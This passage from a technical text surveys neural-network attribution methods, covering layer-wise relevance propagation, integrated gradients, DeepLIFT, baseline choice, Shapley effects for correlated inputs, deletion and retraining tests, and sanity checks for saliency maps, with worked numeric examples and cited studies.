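Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the output value, which it calls relevance, and distributes it backwards through the network one layer at a time. The central principle, as Samek and colleagues state it in the paper with the rooster photograph, is conservation. The relevance in every layer adds up to the same total:

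the sum of R_i over the inputs = ... = the sum of R_j over any layer's units = ... = f(x)

Let a_i be the value of unit i, w_ij the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and z_j the total that unit j receives. Unit i supplies a_i w_ij of this total, so it gets the same fraction of unit j's relevance:

R_i = the sum over j of (a_i w_ij / z_j) × R_j

Software adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

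At A, the output of 0.95 is the sum of 1 from the bias c and -0.05 from the hidden unit h, and these are also their shares of the relevance. The hidden unit's total of 0.05 is the sum of 1 from its bias b, -0.9 from x1 and -0.05 from x2. Dividing these by 0.05 and multiplying by the hidden unit's relevance, -0.05, gives shares of -1 for b, 0.9 for x1 and 0.05 for x2. The shares of the two biases cancel, so the inputs' shares add up to the output. At B, the hidden unit's value is 0, so all the relevance goes to c and none to the inputs.

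These scores equal gradient times input, and Ancona and colleagues proved that they always do when all the nonlinear units are ReLUs. Suppose that the relevance of unit j is its value a_j times the derivative of the output with respect to a_j, as is true of the output itself. The rule then multiplies that derivative by a_j/z_j. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, just like the ReLU's derivative, so the rule reproduces backpropagation. The ratio can behave very differently for other functions. A sigmoid equals 0.5 when its total z_j is zero, so a_j/z_j becomes enormous near that point. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful scores for networks of sigmoid units.

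The proof counts the bias as part of z_j, so biases can absorb some of the relevance, and the inputs' scores need not add up to the output. With all biases set to zero, the inputs' total relevance should equal the logit exactly. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest using this to check LRP software. The rule can also leave the bias out of z_j, which changes the scores. In the earlier example of a ReLU unit with a bias of -10, an input of 11 gets a score of 11 if the rule counts the bias and 1 if it does not.

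Another version passes relevance back only along connections that raise a unit's total, in proportion to how much they raise it. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, derive this rule through deep Taylor decomposition, which applies a Taylor expansion to each unit instead of the whole network. They treat a unit's relevance as its value times a constant. For the reference point, they take the inputs that raise the unit's total and shrink them all by the same fraction until the unit's value is almost zero. A ReLU unit is linear between this point and the actual input, so the expansion is exact, and each input's term is proportional to its positive contribution.

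The argument fails if a positive bias keeps the unit active after those inputs have reached zero. Every weight in the small network is negative and its hidden unit has a bias of 1, so this rule gives both inputs a score of zero even at A. Samek, Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that no single rule works equally well for all models.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids the choice between the derivative at the input and the derivative at the baseline by averaging over the straight line between them. For an input x and a baseline x', the contribution of input i is

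IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at (x' + t(x - x')) dt, with t from 0 to 1

The proof that these contributions add up to f(x) - f(x') takes three steps. Let g(t) = f(x' + t(x - x')), the output at the point a fraction t of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

g'(t) = the sum of (x_i - x'_i) × ∂f/∂x_i at (x' + t(x - x'))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the IG_i. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) - g(0), which is f(x) - f(x'). ReLU networks have no derivative at the points where a unit switches on or off, but a line normally crosses only finitely many of these, so they don't affect the integral.

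At B with a baseline of (0, 0), the line consists of the points (t, t). The inputs sum to 2t, so both derivatives are 1 until t = 0.5 and 0 after that. Each input's average derivative is 0.5, and the contributions are (0.5, 0.5). The line to A never reaches the cap, so the contributions there are again (0.9, 0.05).

For a real network, an analyst approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the total. At B, the derivative is 1 at only nine of 20 points, so each contribution comes out as 0.45 and the total is 10% too low. With 300 points, the error falls to 0.7%.

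The straight line is also a choice. If x1 rises from 0 to 1 before x2 does, x1 gets the whole output at B and x2 gets nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, can also treat them equally but can divide the output differently. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the line, while the Shapley value gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

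Contributions can reveal faults in a network even when nobody knows the correct scores. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical contributions despite having different neighbours. This led them to find a flaw in the network's design that made atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

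### When the methods agree

In a linear model with a baseline of zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP with its basic proportional rule all give input i the score w_i x_i. The LRP rule that follows only positive contributions gives a score of zero to an input that lowers the output. In ReLU networks without biases, gradient times input, LRP with the basic rule and integrated gradients from a zero baseline all give the same scores, which add up to the output. Integrated gradients agrees with the other two because multiplying every input by the same positive number doesn't change which units are active, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input.

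The scores for the small network at B differ because its biases keep the hidden unit on when the inputs are near zero, so the inputs can switch it off. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed for cases like this, is a faster way to handle them. It replaces each unit's slope with its average slope between the baseline and the actual input. Between (0, 0) and B, the hidden unit's total falls from 1 to -1 and its value from 1 to 0. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and DeepLIFT also gives (0.5, 0.5).

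Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, but not in networks that multiply their units' values together. In those networks, DeepLIFT's contributions may not add up to the difference in output.

### What the baseline decides

With (1, 0) as the baseline, the integrated gradients at B become (0, 0). The output is 1 at both the baseline and B, so there is no difference to divide between the inputs. Along the line from the baseline to B, x1 doesn't change, and raising x2 has no effect because x1 has already brought the output to its cap.

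| Baseline for B = (1, 1) | Output at the baseline | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. The baseline determines both the total to be divided and which changes in the input can receive a share of it. An input that equals its baseline value always gets zero, so if the baseline is a black image, a black pixel gets zero even when it is part of a black cat.

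Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the contributions add up to roughly the output itself. They say the baseline should also contain no signal, like a black image or pure noise. Otherwise, it could be a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully chosen change that brings its "elephant" score to zero, and contributions relative to that image would partly reflect the microscope. But black and noise baselines can give different maps, and they argue for black partly because it may produce cleaner pictures.

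Averaging contributions over many baselines avoids picking a single one. If the baselines for B are spread evenly over the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the average contributions are 0.083 each. They add up to 1/6, the difference between the output at B and the average output. The result still depends on the chosen distribution, as in global sensitivity analysis.

### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether scores depend on how a programmer encodes the data. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became -1 and white became 0. To make a second network for the shifted images, they adjusted the first-layer biases. The two networks have identical weights and always give the same output for the same digit,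 and both are 98.3% accurate. They also have the same gradients, so plain gradient maps do not change.

Gradient times input failed the test, as did LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. In the small network, the equivalent step is to subtract 1 from both inputs and change the hidden unit's bias from 1 to -1. Point A becomes (-0.1, -0.95), and gradient times input changes from (0.9, 0.05) to (-0.1, -0.95). Both scores are now negative, and x2 has the larger score in magnitude instead of x1.

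Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value, which is black in either encoding. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the data by a chequered pattern instead of a constant. Integrated gradients with the black baseline failed this version, and the pattern appeared in the map. PatternAttribution passed both versions because it sets its reference from how the data vary, which does not change when the same shift is added to every image.

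The test is a stronger objection to gradient times input than to integrated gradients. If an analyst shifts the baseline together with the data, integrated gradients gives the same scores, because neither the distance from the baseline nor the derivatives along the line change. The failures came from keeping zero, or a uniform image, as the baseline after the shift had changed its meaning. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so an analyst must make sure that zero means "absent" in the data.

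### Contributions against sensitivity scores

An early comparison by Samek and colleagues (2017) helped establish the view that contributions explain predictions better than gradients do. They ran deletion tests on GoogleNet, an image classifier from 2014, replacing patches of 9 by 9 pixels in 5,040 photographs with random values. They also tested a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, deleting words from 4,154 documents. The classifier's score for the photographs and the network's accuracy on the documents both fell faster when the order of deletion came from LRP rather than from sensitivity analysis.

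The maps differed in ways that fit these results. For a photograph of a volcano, sensitivity analysis gave high scores to parts of the sky. For a post about space sickness that the network had correctly classified as medicine, both methods highlighted words such as "sickness" and "discomfort". Only LRP showed that "astronaut" and "Shuttle" counted against that topic.

A deletion test favours methods that explain the output value because deletion is a large change from the actual input towards absence. In a linear model, setting x_i to zero lowers the output by exactly w_i x_i, so no ranking can do better than gradient times input. In the earlier investment example, deleting the first investment lowers the final capital far more than deleting the second, but the derivatives rank the second investment first. Unsigned sensitivity scores have a further disadvantage because they can rank an input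 highly when deleting it would raise the output.

The comparison is good evidence that LRP predicts the effects of removing inputs better than the gradient does, but it provides little evidence about which method is better for someone planning a small change. A test that changed every input by the same tiny amount would favour gradients as strongly as this one favours LRP. Deletion tests also have other weaknesses, such as creating images that are unfamiliar to the network.

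Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, avoided deletion by using artificial data in which the target was the sum of separate, known effects of 12 features, plus noise. They trained networks to predict the target and measured how closely each feature's scores followed its true effects across 1,000 test cases. They repeated this 200 times for each type of data.

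Plain gradients and SmoothGrad generally had correlations close to zero with the true effects, and sometimes strongly negative ones for yes-or-no features. Gradient times input and LRP with the basic rule did well on linear effects but worse on curved or stepped ones. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with each feature's average as the baseline did well throughout, as did methods that average over many baselines.

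Gradients fail the test because of how it defines an effect, since a linear effect varies from case to case while its derivative stays the same. Like a deletion test, this experiment measures how well a method explains output values.

The ranking of methods changed when Koenen and Wright used 20 features, only ten of which affected the target, and checked whether each method ranked those ten highest. Plain gradients separated these ten from the rest almost perfectly for linear and categorical effects, and also did very well for nonlinear effects when training data were scarce. Integrated gradients with a single baseline did worse, because an important feature gets a contribution near zero whenever its value is close to the baseline. Methods with many baselines were the most reliable overall.

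Scaling the data mattered for much the same reason as in the input-shift test. Methods with a fixed baseline of zero performed worse when the features' averages were not zero, and using those averages as the baseline largely fixed this. Koenen and Wright conclude that differences in baselines are the main reason methods disagree.

That conclusion is too broad for this evidence, because the features in the experiment were independent and did not interact. When a function is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give identical contributions from the same baseline, even if those effects are nonlinear. The experiment therefore could not show whether the two methods divide interactions differently.

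### Removing several inputs at once

Ancona and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it for a given n if, for every set of n inputs, the sum of their scores equals the fall in the output when all of them are set to zero. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline satisfies it when n is the total number of inputs, meaning the contributions add up to the whole difference in output.

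No scores at B can satisfy Sensitivity-n for both n = 1 and n = 2. Removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1.

Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared (gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and occlusion) all satisfy the requirement for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case the methods are identical. Individual methods can also satisfy it for some nonlinear functions. For f = x1² + x2² with a zero baseline, occlusion and integrated gradients both give scores of x1² and x2², which correctly predict the effect of every removal, while gradient times input gives scores twice as large. Occlusion and integrated gradients fail the requirement when inputs interact,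 and inputs interact a great deal in almost any useful network.

Since perfect scores are impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of features of a given size and computed the correlation between the sum of the scores and the change in output. They averaged the results over about 1,000 inputs and varied the set size from one feature to about 80% of all features. Occlusion did best for very small sets and got steadily worse as the sets grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were generally better for large sets. On a simple network that judged film reviews, all the methods were nearly perfect because the network mostly added up the effects of separate words.

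The result of a deletion test can depend on how many pixels are deleted, as their test on a handwritten zero shows. Deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the score faster at first, but integrated gradients overtook it after about 20 deletions. Part of the evidence for a zero is the empty space in the middle. Filling in one pixel there barely affects the score, but filling in many has a larger effect. Integrated gradients gave this area high attributions, while occlusion did not.

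### Relevance propagation in transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which contain operations that the original LRP rules did not cover. One is normalisation, which divides a list of values by a measure of their spread. Multiplying every value by a positive number t leaves the result unchanged, so f(t x) = f(x). Differentiating with respect to t shows that the products of inputs and derivatives add up to zero, so the scores that gradient times input assigns to the inputs of a normalisation step always sum to zero, whatever its output. LRP avoids this by treating the measure of spread as a constant.

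Another is attention, which builds a new representation of each token by summing information from other tokens, each multiplied by an attention weight. Both the information and the weights depend on the text. One version of LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the information. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the two. Arras, Puri and colleagues show that software can compute either version as gradient times input with altered derivatives. In their tests, this made AttnLRP about 1.5 to 2 times faster.

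You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, point out that when products are split in half, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, x1 × x2 × x3 at (2, 3, 4) has an output of 24. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x2 by x3 first, they are 12, 6 and 6, even though the function is the same. Integrated gradients from zero gives each input 8 in both cases, because it uses only derivatives of the function.

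You and colleagues also compared scores for BERT with the effect of removing single words from film reviews. On individual sentences, the average correlation was 0.52 for LRP with constant attention weights, 0.22 for AttnLRP and -0.05 for integrated gradients. On full reviews, it was 0.26, 0.25 and 0.00. They rescaled each set of scores to add up to 1. This reverses the signs whenever the original total is negative, which may have lowered some of the correlations.

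Their deletion tests ranked the methods differently. The score was how much more of the prediction survived when they deleted the lowest-scoring words first than when they deleted the highest-scoring first. On full reviews, LRP with constant weights scored 6.75 and AttnLRP 6.36, against 3.14 for removing words one at a time and -0.72 for integrated gradients. Single-word removal, which was the standard in the first comparison, came a distant third. As Ancona and colleagues found for occlusion, the effects of separate removals are a poor guide to the effect of many removals together.

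Removing words also changes the attention weights, so Huang and Chan distinguish tests that let the model recompute these weights from tests that keep the original ones. LRP with constant weights matches the second kind of test more closely. Its lead in You and colleagues' first comparison is therefore surprising, because they removed words without freezing the attention weights.

Grammar can be used to test explanations without deleting any inputs. Arras, Puri and colleagues used about 29,000 examples in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the logits of the two forms and checked whether either of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. The table shows how often this was the case when the model chose the correct form.

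| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

The plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP on BERT but barely better than chance on Llama. Gradient times input, which should explain the output value, did worse than the plain gradient on two of the three models. ALTI-Logit, another method that divides up the logit, did best on GPT-2, at 0.867. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods varies so much between models. The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb uses the verb's subject to do so, which is likely but not certain.

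More recent results from biology support the same conclusion. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, explained how transformers identify cell types from gene activity. They used the same kind of two-way deletion test as You and colleagues, in which higher scores are better.

| Method | Cell2Sentence (410 million parameters) | Cell2Sentence (2 billion parameters) | scGPT |
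|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | -1.576 |
| Gradient times input | -0.600 | -0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | -0.008 |

Integrated gradients came close to LRP on the smaller Cell2Sentence model but did worse than random on scGPT. Its contributions always add up to the correct total, so a correct total does not guarantee that each input gets the right share. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used this test to choose the LRP rules for each model, which gave LRP an advantage.

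LRP's need for special rules is becoming less of an obstacle. *Always Keep Your Promises*, a 2025 paper on software called DynamicLRP, reports rules for 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules at run time to reduce false statements by models that handle both images and text.

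Researchers can also learn the scores instead of deriving them from a formula. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) do this to rank the internal components of a language model. At each training step, they choose a random number k, keep the k highest-scoring components mostly unchanged, largely replace the values of the rest with values from a different input, and adjust the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour. They prove that a single step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients, so the gain over that method comes from further training.

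On a public benchmark that measures how well the top-ranked components preserve a model's preference for the right answer, Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next-best method. The method's training goal closely resembles the benchmark, which gives it the same kind of advantage that contributions have in a deletion test. They regard this as a strength. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers methods whose scores must add up to a fixed total, and they suggested, as one remedy, optimising directly for the task at hand.

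## Correlated inputs, unfamiliar inputs and networks that make the same predictions

A relevance score can be correct and still mislead its reader. Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two thermometers in the same tank, and they agree in every recorded case. The small network f = min(1, x1 + x2) then makes the same predictions as g = min(1, 2 x1), which ignores the second thermometer, so no accuracy test on such data can distinguish them. But where their outputs are below 1, the gradient of f is (1, 1) and the gradient of g is (2, 0). At (0.4, 0.4), where both outputs are 0.8, occlusion and integrated gradients from zero both give (0.4, 0.4) for f and (0.8, 0) for g.

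Infinitely many networks make these same predictions, because min(1, a x1 + (2 - a) x2) makes them for any number a. With a = 100, the gradient is (100, -98), so the second thermometer appears to lower the output sharply. The details of training determine which of these networks an engineer gets. A penalty on squared weights favours f over g, because 1² + 1² is less than 2², but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights is the same for both.

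Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about feature rankings. They require a ranking to reflect the model it describes, stay the same when the model is retrained from a different random seed, and put every pair of features in order. If two equally good models rely on two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can meet all three requirements. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but Caraker and colleagues also measured how often it happens. Using gradient-boosted decision trees rather than neural networks, they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models cut reversals to below 1%, with ties for interchangeable features. However, the average describes the training procedure, not the individual model that a bank, for example, might use and have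 to explain.

### Variance shares for dependent inputs

Correlation also undermines Sobol indices. The variance splits cleanly among independent inputs because the product of any two different pieces of the decomposition averages to zero. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show how this fails for a weighted sum of two normally distributed inputs with correlation ρ. For the plain sum x1 + x2, with both variances equal to 1, the usual formulas give the pieces

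f_1 = (1 + ρ) x1

f_2 = (1 + ρ) x2

f_12 = -ρ (x1 + x2)

The last piece is an interaction term, even though the function has no interaction. With ρ = 0.8, each first-order index is 0.9 and each total index is 0.1. The first-order indices add up to 1.8, and each total index is smaller than the first-order index it should include. Knowing x1 reveals most of x2, so the first-order index of x1 includes much of the effect of x2. Once x2 is known, little variance remains for x1 to explain, so the total index of x1 is small.

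For the two thermometers, both first-order indices are 1 and both total indices are 0. An analyst who discards every input with a total index of 0 would discard both thermometers.

Statisticians have extended the decomposition to dependent inputs, but Owen and Prieur object that the extension requires conditions that fail even for correlated normal inputs, and that it can give an input negative importance. An input that has no effect on the function would then rank above one that does.

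Shapley effects avoid both problems by dividing up the variance that groups of inputs explain. Learning one more input never reduces the variance explained, so no share is negative, and the shares always add up to the whole variance. For independent inputs, a Shapley effect is at least the first-order index and at most the total index. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows that these bounds can fail when inputs are dependent. The order is reversed in the example with ρ = 0.8, where each input has a total index of 0.1, a Shapley effect of 0.5 and a first-order index of 0.9.

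Each thermometer also receives half, whether the network is f or g. Shapley effects depend only on the outputs over the data distribution, so networks with the same outputs there get the same shares. This removes the disagreement between f and g but hides that g ignores x2. Owen and Prieur find equal shares reasonable when each input determines the other, because the output is then as much a function of one as of the other.

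The result is harder to defend when the correlation is imperfect. If the output is x1, and x2 is an unused input whose correlation with x1 is ρ, the share of x2 is ρ²/2, or 0.32 for ρ = 0.8. This makes it harder to identify inputs that can be discarded. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, divide the variance differently, so that such an input gets a share of zero. But their method also starts from the variance that each group of inputs explains, which is the same for f and g, so it cannot distinguish those two networks either. Shapley effects also mix interaction with dependence, as Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*. A share of one half therefore does not show how much comes from each.

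Hirono and Goda (2026), in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, give two reasons why Shapley effects take a lot of computation to estimate. First, the number of groups of inputs doubles with every added input. Analysts can reduce this computation by sampling random orders of the inputs, since each order gives one estimate for every input. Second, analysts must be able to fix any group of inputs and draw plausible values for the others.

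Those values can be difficult to draw even when all the inputs are easy to simulate together. For example, an engineer might first draw the average strength of the wind and then the load from a particular gust. Drawing the average strength for a fixed load reverses that order, and there may be no simple formula for it. Hirono and Goda instead use a long chain of small random steps that approaches the required distribution, and correct for stopping early. For a photograph, the equivalent task is to sample realistic contents for any set of missing patches, which requires a second model that generates images.

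### Inputs unlike the data

The networks f and g give different outputs only when the two thermometer readings differ, and neither network has any training data for such inputs. Occlusion still creates them, for example by changing (0.4, 0.4) to (0, 0.4), and independent sampling draws points from the whole square. A photograph with a grey patch or a review with half its words missing is unfamiliar in the same way.

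Permutation importance, a common global measure, shuffles one input's values across cases and records how much worse the predictions become. This can pair values that never occur together. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue that such pairings cause extrapolation errors in all non-trivial measures of importance. They propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the inputs that preserve their correlations.

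Researchers disagree about whether a network's outputs at such points are worth knowing, most clearly in the case of Shapley values for a single prediction. The interventional version fixes some inputs and draws the others from the data without regard to the fixed values. The conditional version draws only values that could occur alongside the fixed ones. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the interventional version "true to the model", because it gives credit only to inputs the model uses, and the conditional version "true to the data", because it accounts for the correlations between inputs.

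Suppose the temperature in the tank is uniform between 0 and 1. The average output is then 0.75, and the Shapley values at (0.4, 0.4) divide up the 0.05 difference between the output there and this average.

| Version | Shares of x1 and x2 in f | Shares of x1 and x2 in g |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.025 and 0.025 | 0.05 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.025 and 0.025 | 0.025 and 0.025 |

Only the interventional version shows that g ignores the second thermometer. This matters if that thermometer breaks and reads zero, because f's output would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 while g's would stay the same. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation.

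Aas and colleagues took the opposite view for risk management. They objected that the interventional version evaluates the model at points that never occur in the data, and so gives implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. The network with a = 100 is an example. Setting x1 to zero at (0.4, 0.4) lowers its output from 0.8 to -39.2, which gives x1 an occlusion score of 40. The score is correct, but it doesn't apply to temperatures in the tank, where x1 never changes without x2.

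*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right version depends on the application. An engineer debugging a network or preparing for broken sensors needs the interventional version, while a scientist using a network to learn which measurements carry information about the world needs the conditional one. Sarpong and Commey also mention a compromise that makes interventional changes but keeps only realistic combinations of inputs. It cannot help with the thermometers, because no realistic combination changes one of them alone.

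Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, want a saliency method to give identical results for any two networks with identical outputs across a dataset. Such a method would have to give the same results for f and g, so they take a side in this dispute without mentioning it. Sundararajan and colleagues' original requirement is easier to accept because it covers only networks that have the same output for every possible input.

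### Deletion tests and retraining

Like the scores it evaluates, a deletion test can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. A photograph with half its patches overwritten is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was removed.

The output can also move in the wrong direction. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to small photographs from CIFAR-100. The noisy images looked more typical of their class than the originals, judging by the logits of an ordinary ResNet. In a deletion test that records logits, removing useful pixels could therefore look like an improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

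They also ran a version of the test that replaces the least relevant pixels with the image's average value and measures accuracy, which should stay high if the ranking is good. Rankings from two other networks, which they had trained to have smoother gradients, did better on the ordinary ResNet than rankings from its own gradients. A ranking can therefore pass a deletion test without coming from the network being tested. Perhaps any ranking that follows the objects in a picture does well on the test, or the ResNet's own gradients were too noisy to rank its pixels well.

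Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix in 2019. They delete the top-ranked pixels from every image, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The altered images are no longer unfamiliar, because the new network was trained on them. But the test now measures how well a new network can predict without the deleted inputs, which doesn't show whether the original network used them. The network g uses only x1, so a correct ranking puts x1 first. If an analyst deletes x1 and retrains, the new network can learn min(1, 2 x2) and lose no accuracy, so the correct ranking fails the test.

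For linear models, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) derives the exact difference between dropping an input and shuffling it. If the model is refitted without an input, the other coefficients change to make up for whatever part of that input the others can predict. In the earlier example of x1 + x2 with ρ = 0.8, dropping x1 and refitting raises the coefficient of x2 from 1 to 1.8, and the mean squared change in the predictions is 0.36. Shuffling x1 without refitting gives a mean squared change of 2, whatever the correlation. Refitting measures what x1 adds to the information in x2, while shuffling measures how heavily the fitted model relies on x1.

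Retraining on images has a further flaw. If a ranking selects exactly the pixels that show a dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise.

### Logits with arbitrary gradients

The networks f and g agree on the data but differ elsewhere. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the gradients of logits can differ even between classifiers that give the same probabilities for every possible input. Let t(x) be any function of the input, and add it to every logit. The new probability of class c is

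exp(z_c + t) / (exp(z_1 + t) + ... + exp(z_n + t))

Every term contains the factor exp(t), so it cancels and the probability stays the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of t. We can give one logit any desired gradient at a chosen image by making t a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights equal to the desired gradient minus the current one.

For example, let the "dog" logit be the output of the small network and the "cat" logit be 0. At A, the gradient of the "dog" logit is (1, 1). Adding 10 x2 - x1 to both logits changes this gradient to (0, 11), so x1 appears irrelevant even though every probability is unchanged. The gradient of the difference between the two logits is still (1, 1), because the added term cancels.

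Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this to redirect the heat maps of a real image classifier, VGG19. They used Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the activations and gradients in a late layer of the network. They set t to ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer and added it to every logit. The heat maps for a football, a maze and a dog then all highlighted the top left corner, while heat maps based on probabilities did not change.

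Someone could tamper with a public model in this way, and users who checked only its predictions would not notice. Further training would not undo the change, because the loss does not depend on t. Lerma and Lucas suggest that the problem might also arise by accident, but their demonstration used three pictures and a deliberate alteration, so it is no evidence that this happens. In practice, logit gradients often pick out the right object. Srinivas and Fleuret think this is because logits also reflect how typical an image is of its class. The gradients did better in deletion tests when they trained networks to strengthen this property, and worse when they weakened it.

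Differentiating the probabilities or the loss avoids this problem, because t cannot affect them, but this remedy has three limits. First, these gradients are close to zero where the network is confident, so random effects of training can easily dominate them. Second, they can still differ between networks that agree only on the data, as f and g do. Third, Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny change in the loss can greatly change its gradient. Adding ε sin(m x) to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change the derivative by mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, a change too small to matter for accuracy can shift the derivative by 10.

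### Tests with randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether very different networks can have the same map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. In one version they randomised the layers cumulatively, starting at the output, and in another they randomised only a single layer. They also compared the network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which have no real relationship to the inputs. A map that stays the same after these changes cannot help anyone debug the network.

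*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels, among the methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses neither the network nor its training data. Leavitt and Morcos report that the two were often very similar. People find edges striking, so a map that traces them looks convincing whatever the network has learned.

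Leavitt and Morcos conclude that many saliency methods failed, but the failures seem to occur mainly in methods that modify the gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomising the weights. For one image classifier, randomising just the last layer reduced the rank correlation between the original and new integrated gradients to almost zero. The paper also warns that the outcome depends on how the new weights are drawn.

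*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a more serious objection. A picture of one object on a plain background has little else to highlight, so a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps even if the method works properly. The paper therefore used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. This time guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one, so it passed the check, as did the plain gradient.

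Both findings can be true, because guided backpropagation can respond to the weights when the task requires distinguishing between parts of the input, and trace edges when it does not. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method, because a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would produce a completely new map after every change and so would pass. Researchers still run the test as a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it on a new image classifier and found the maps more similar by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation, so the choice of measure also affects the result.

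### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers methods that divide the output among the input features, such as integrated gradients. It shows that a person who sees only the scores may do no better than chance at telling whether the output rises or falls as a given feature moves within a chosen range around its current value.

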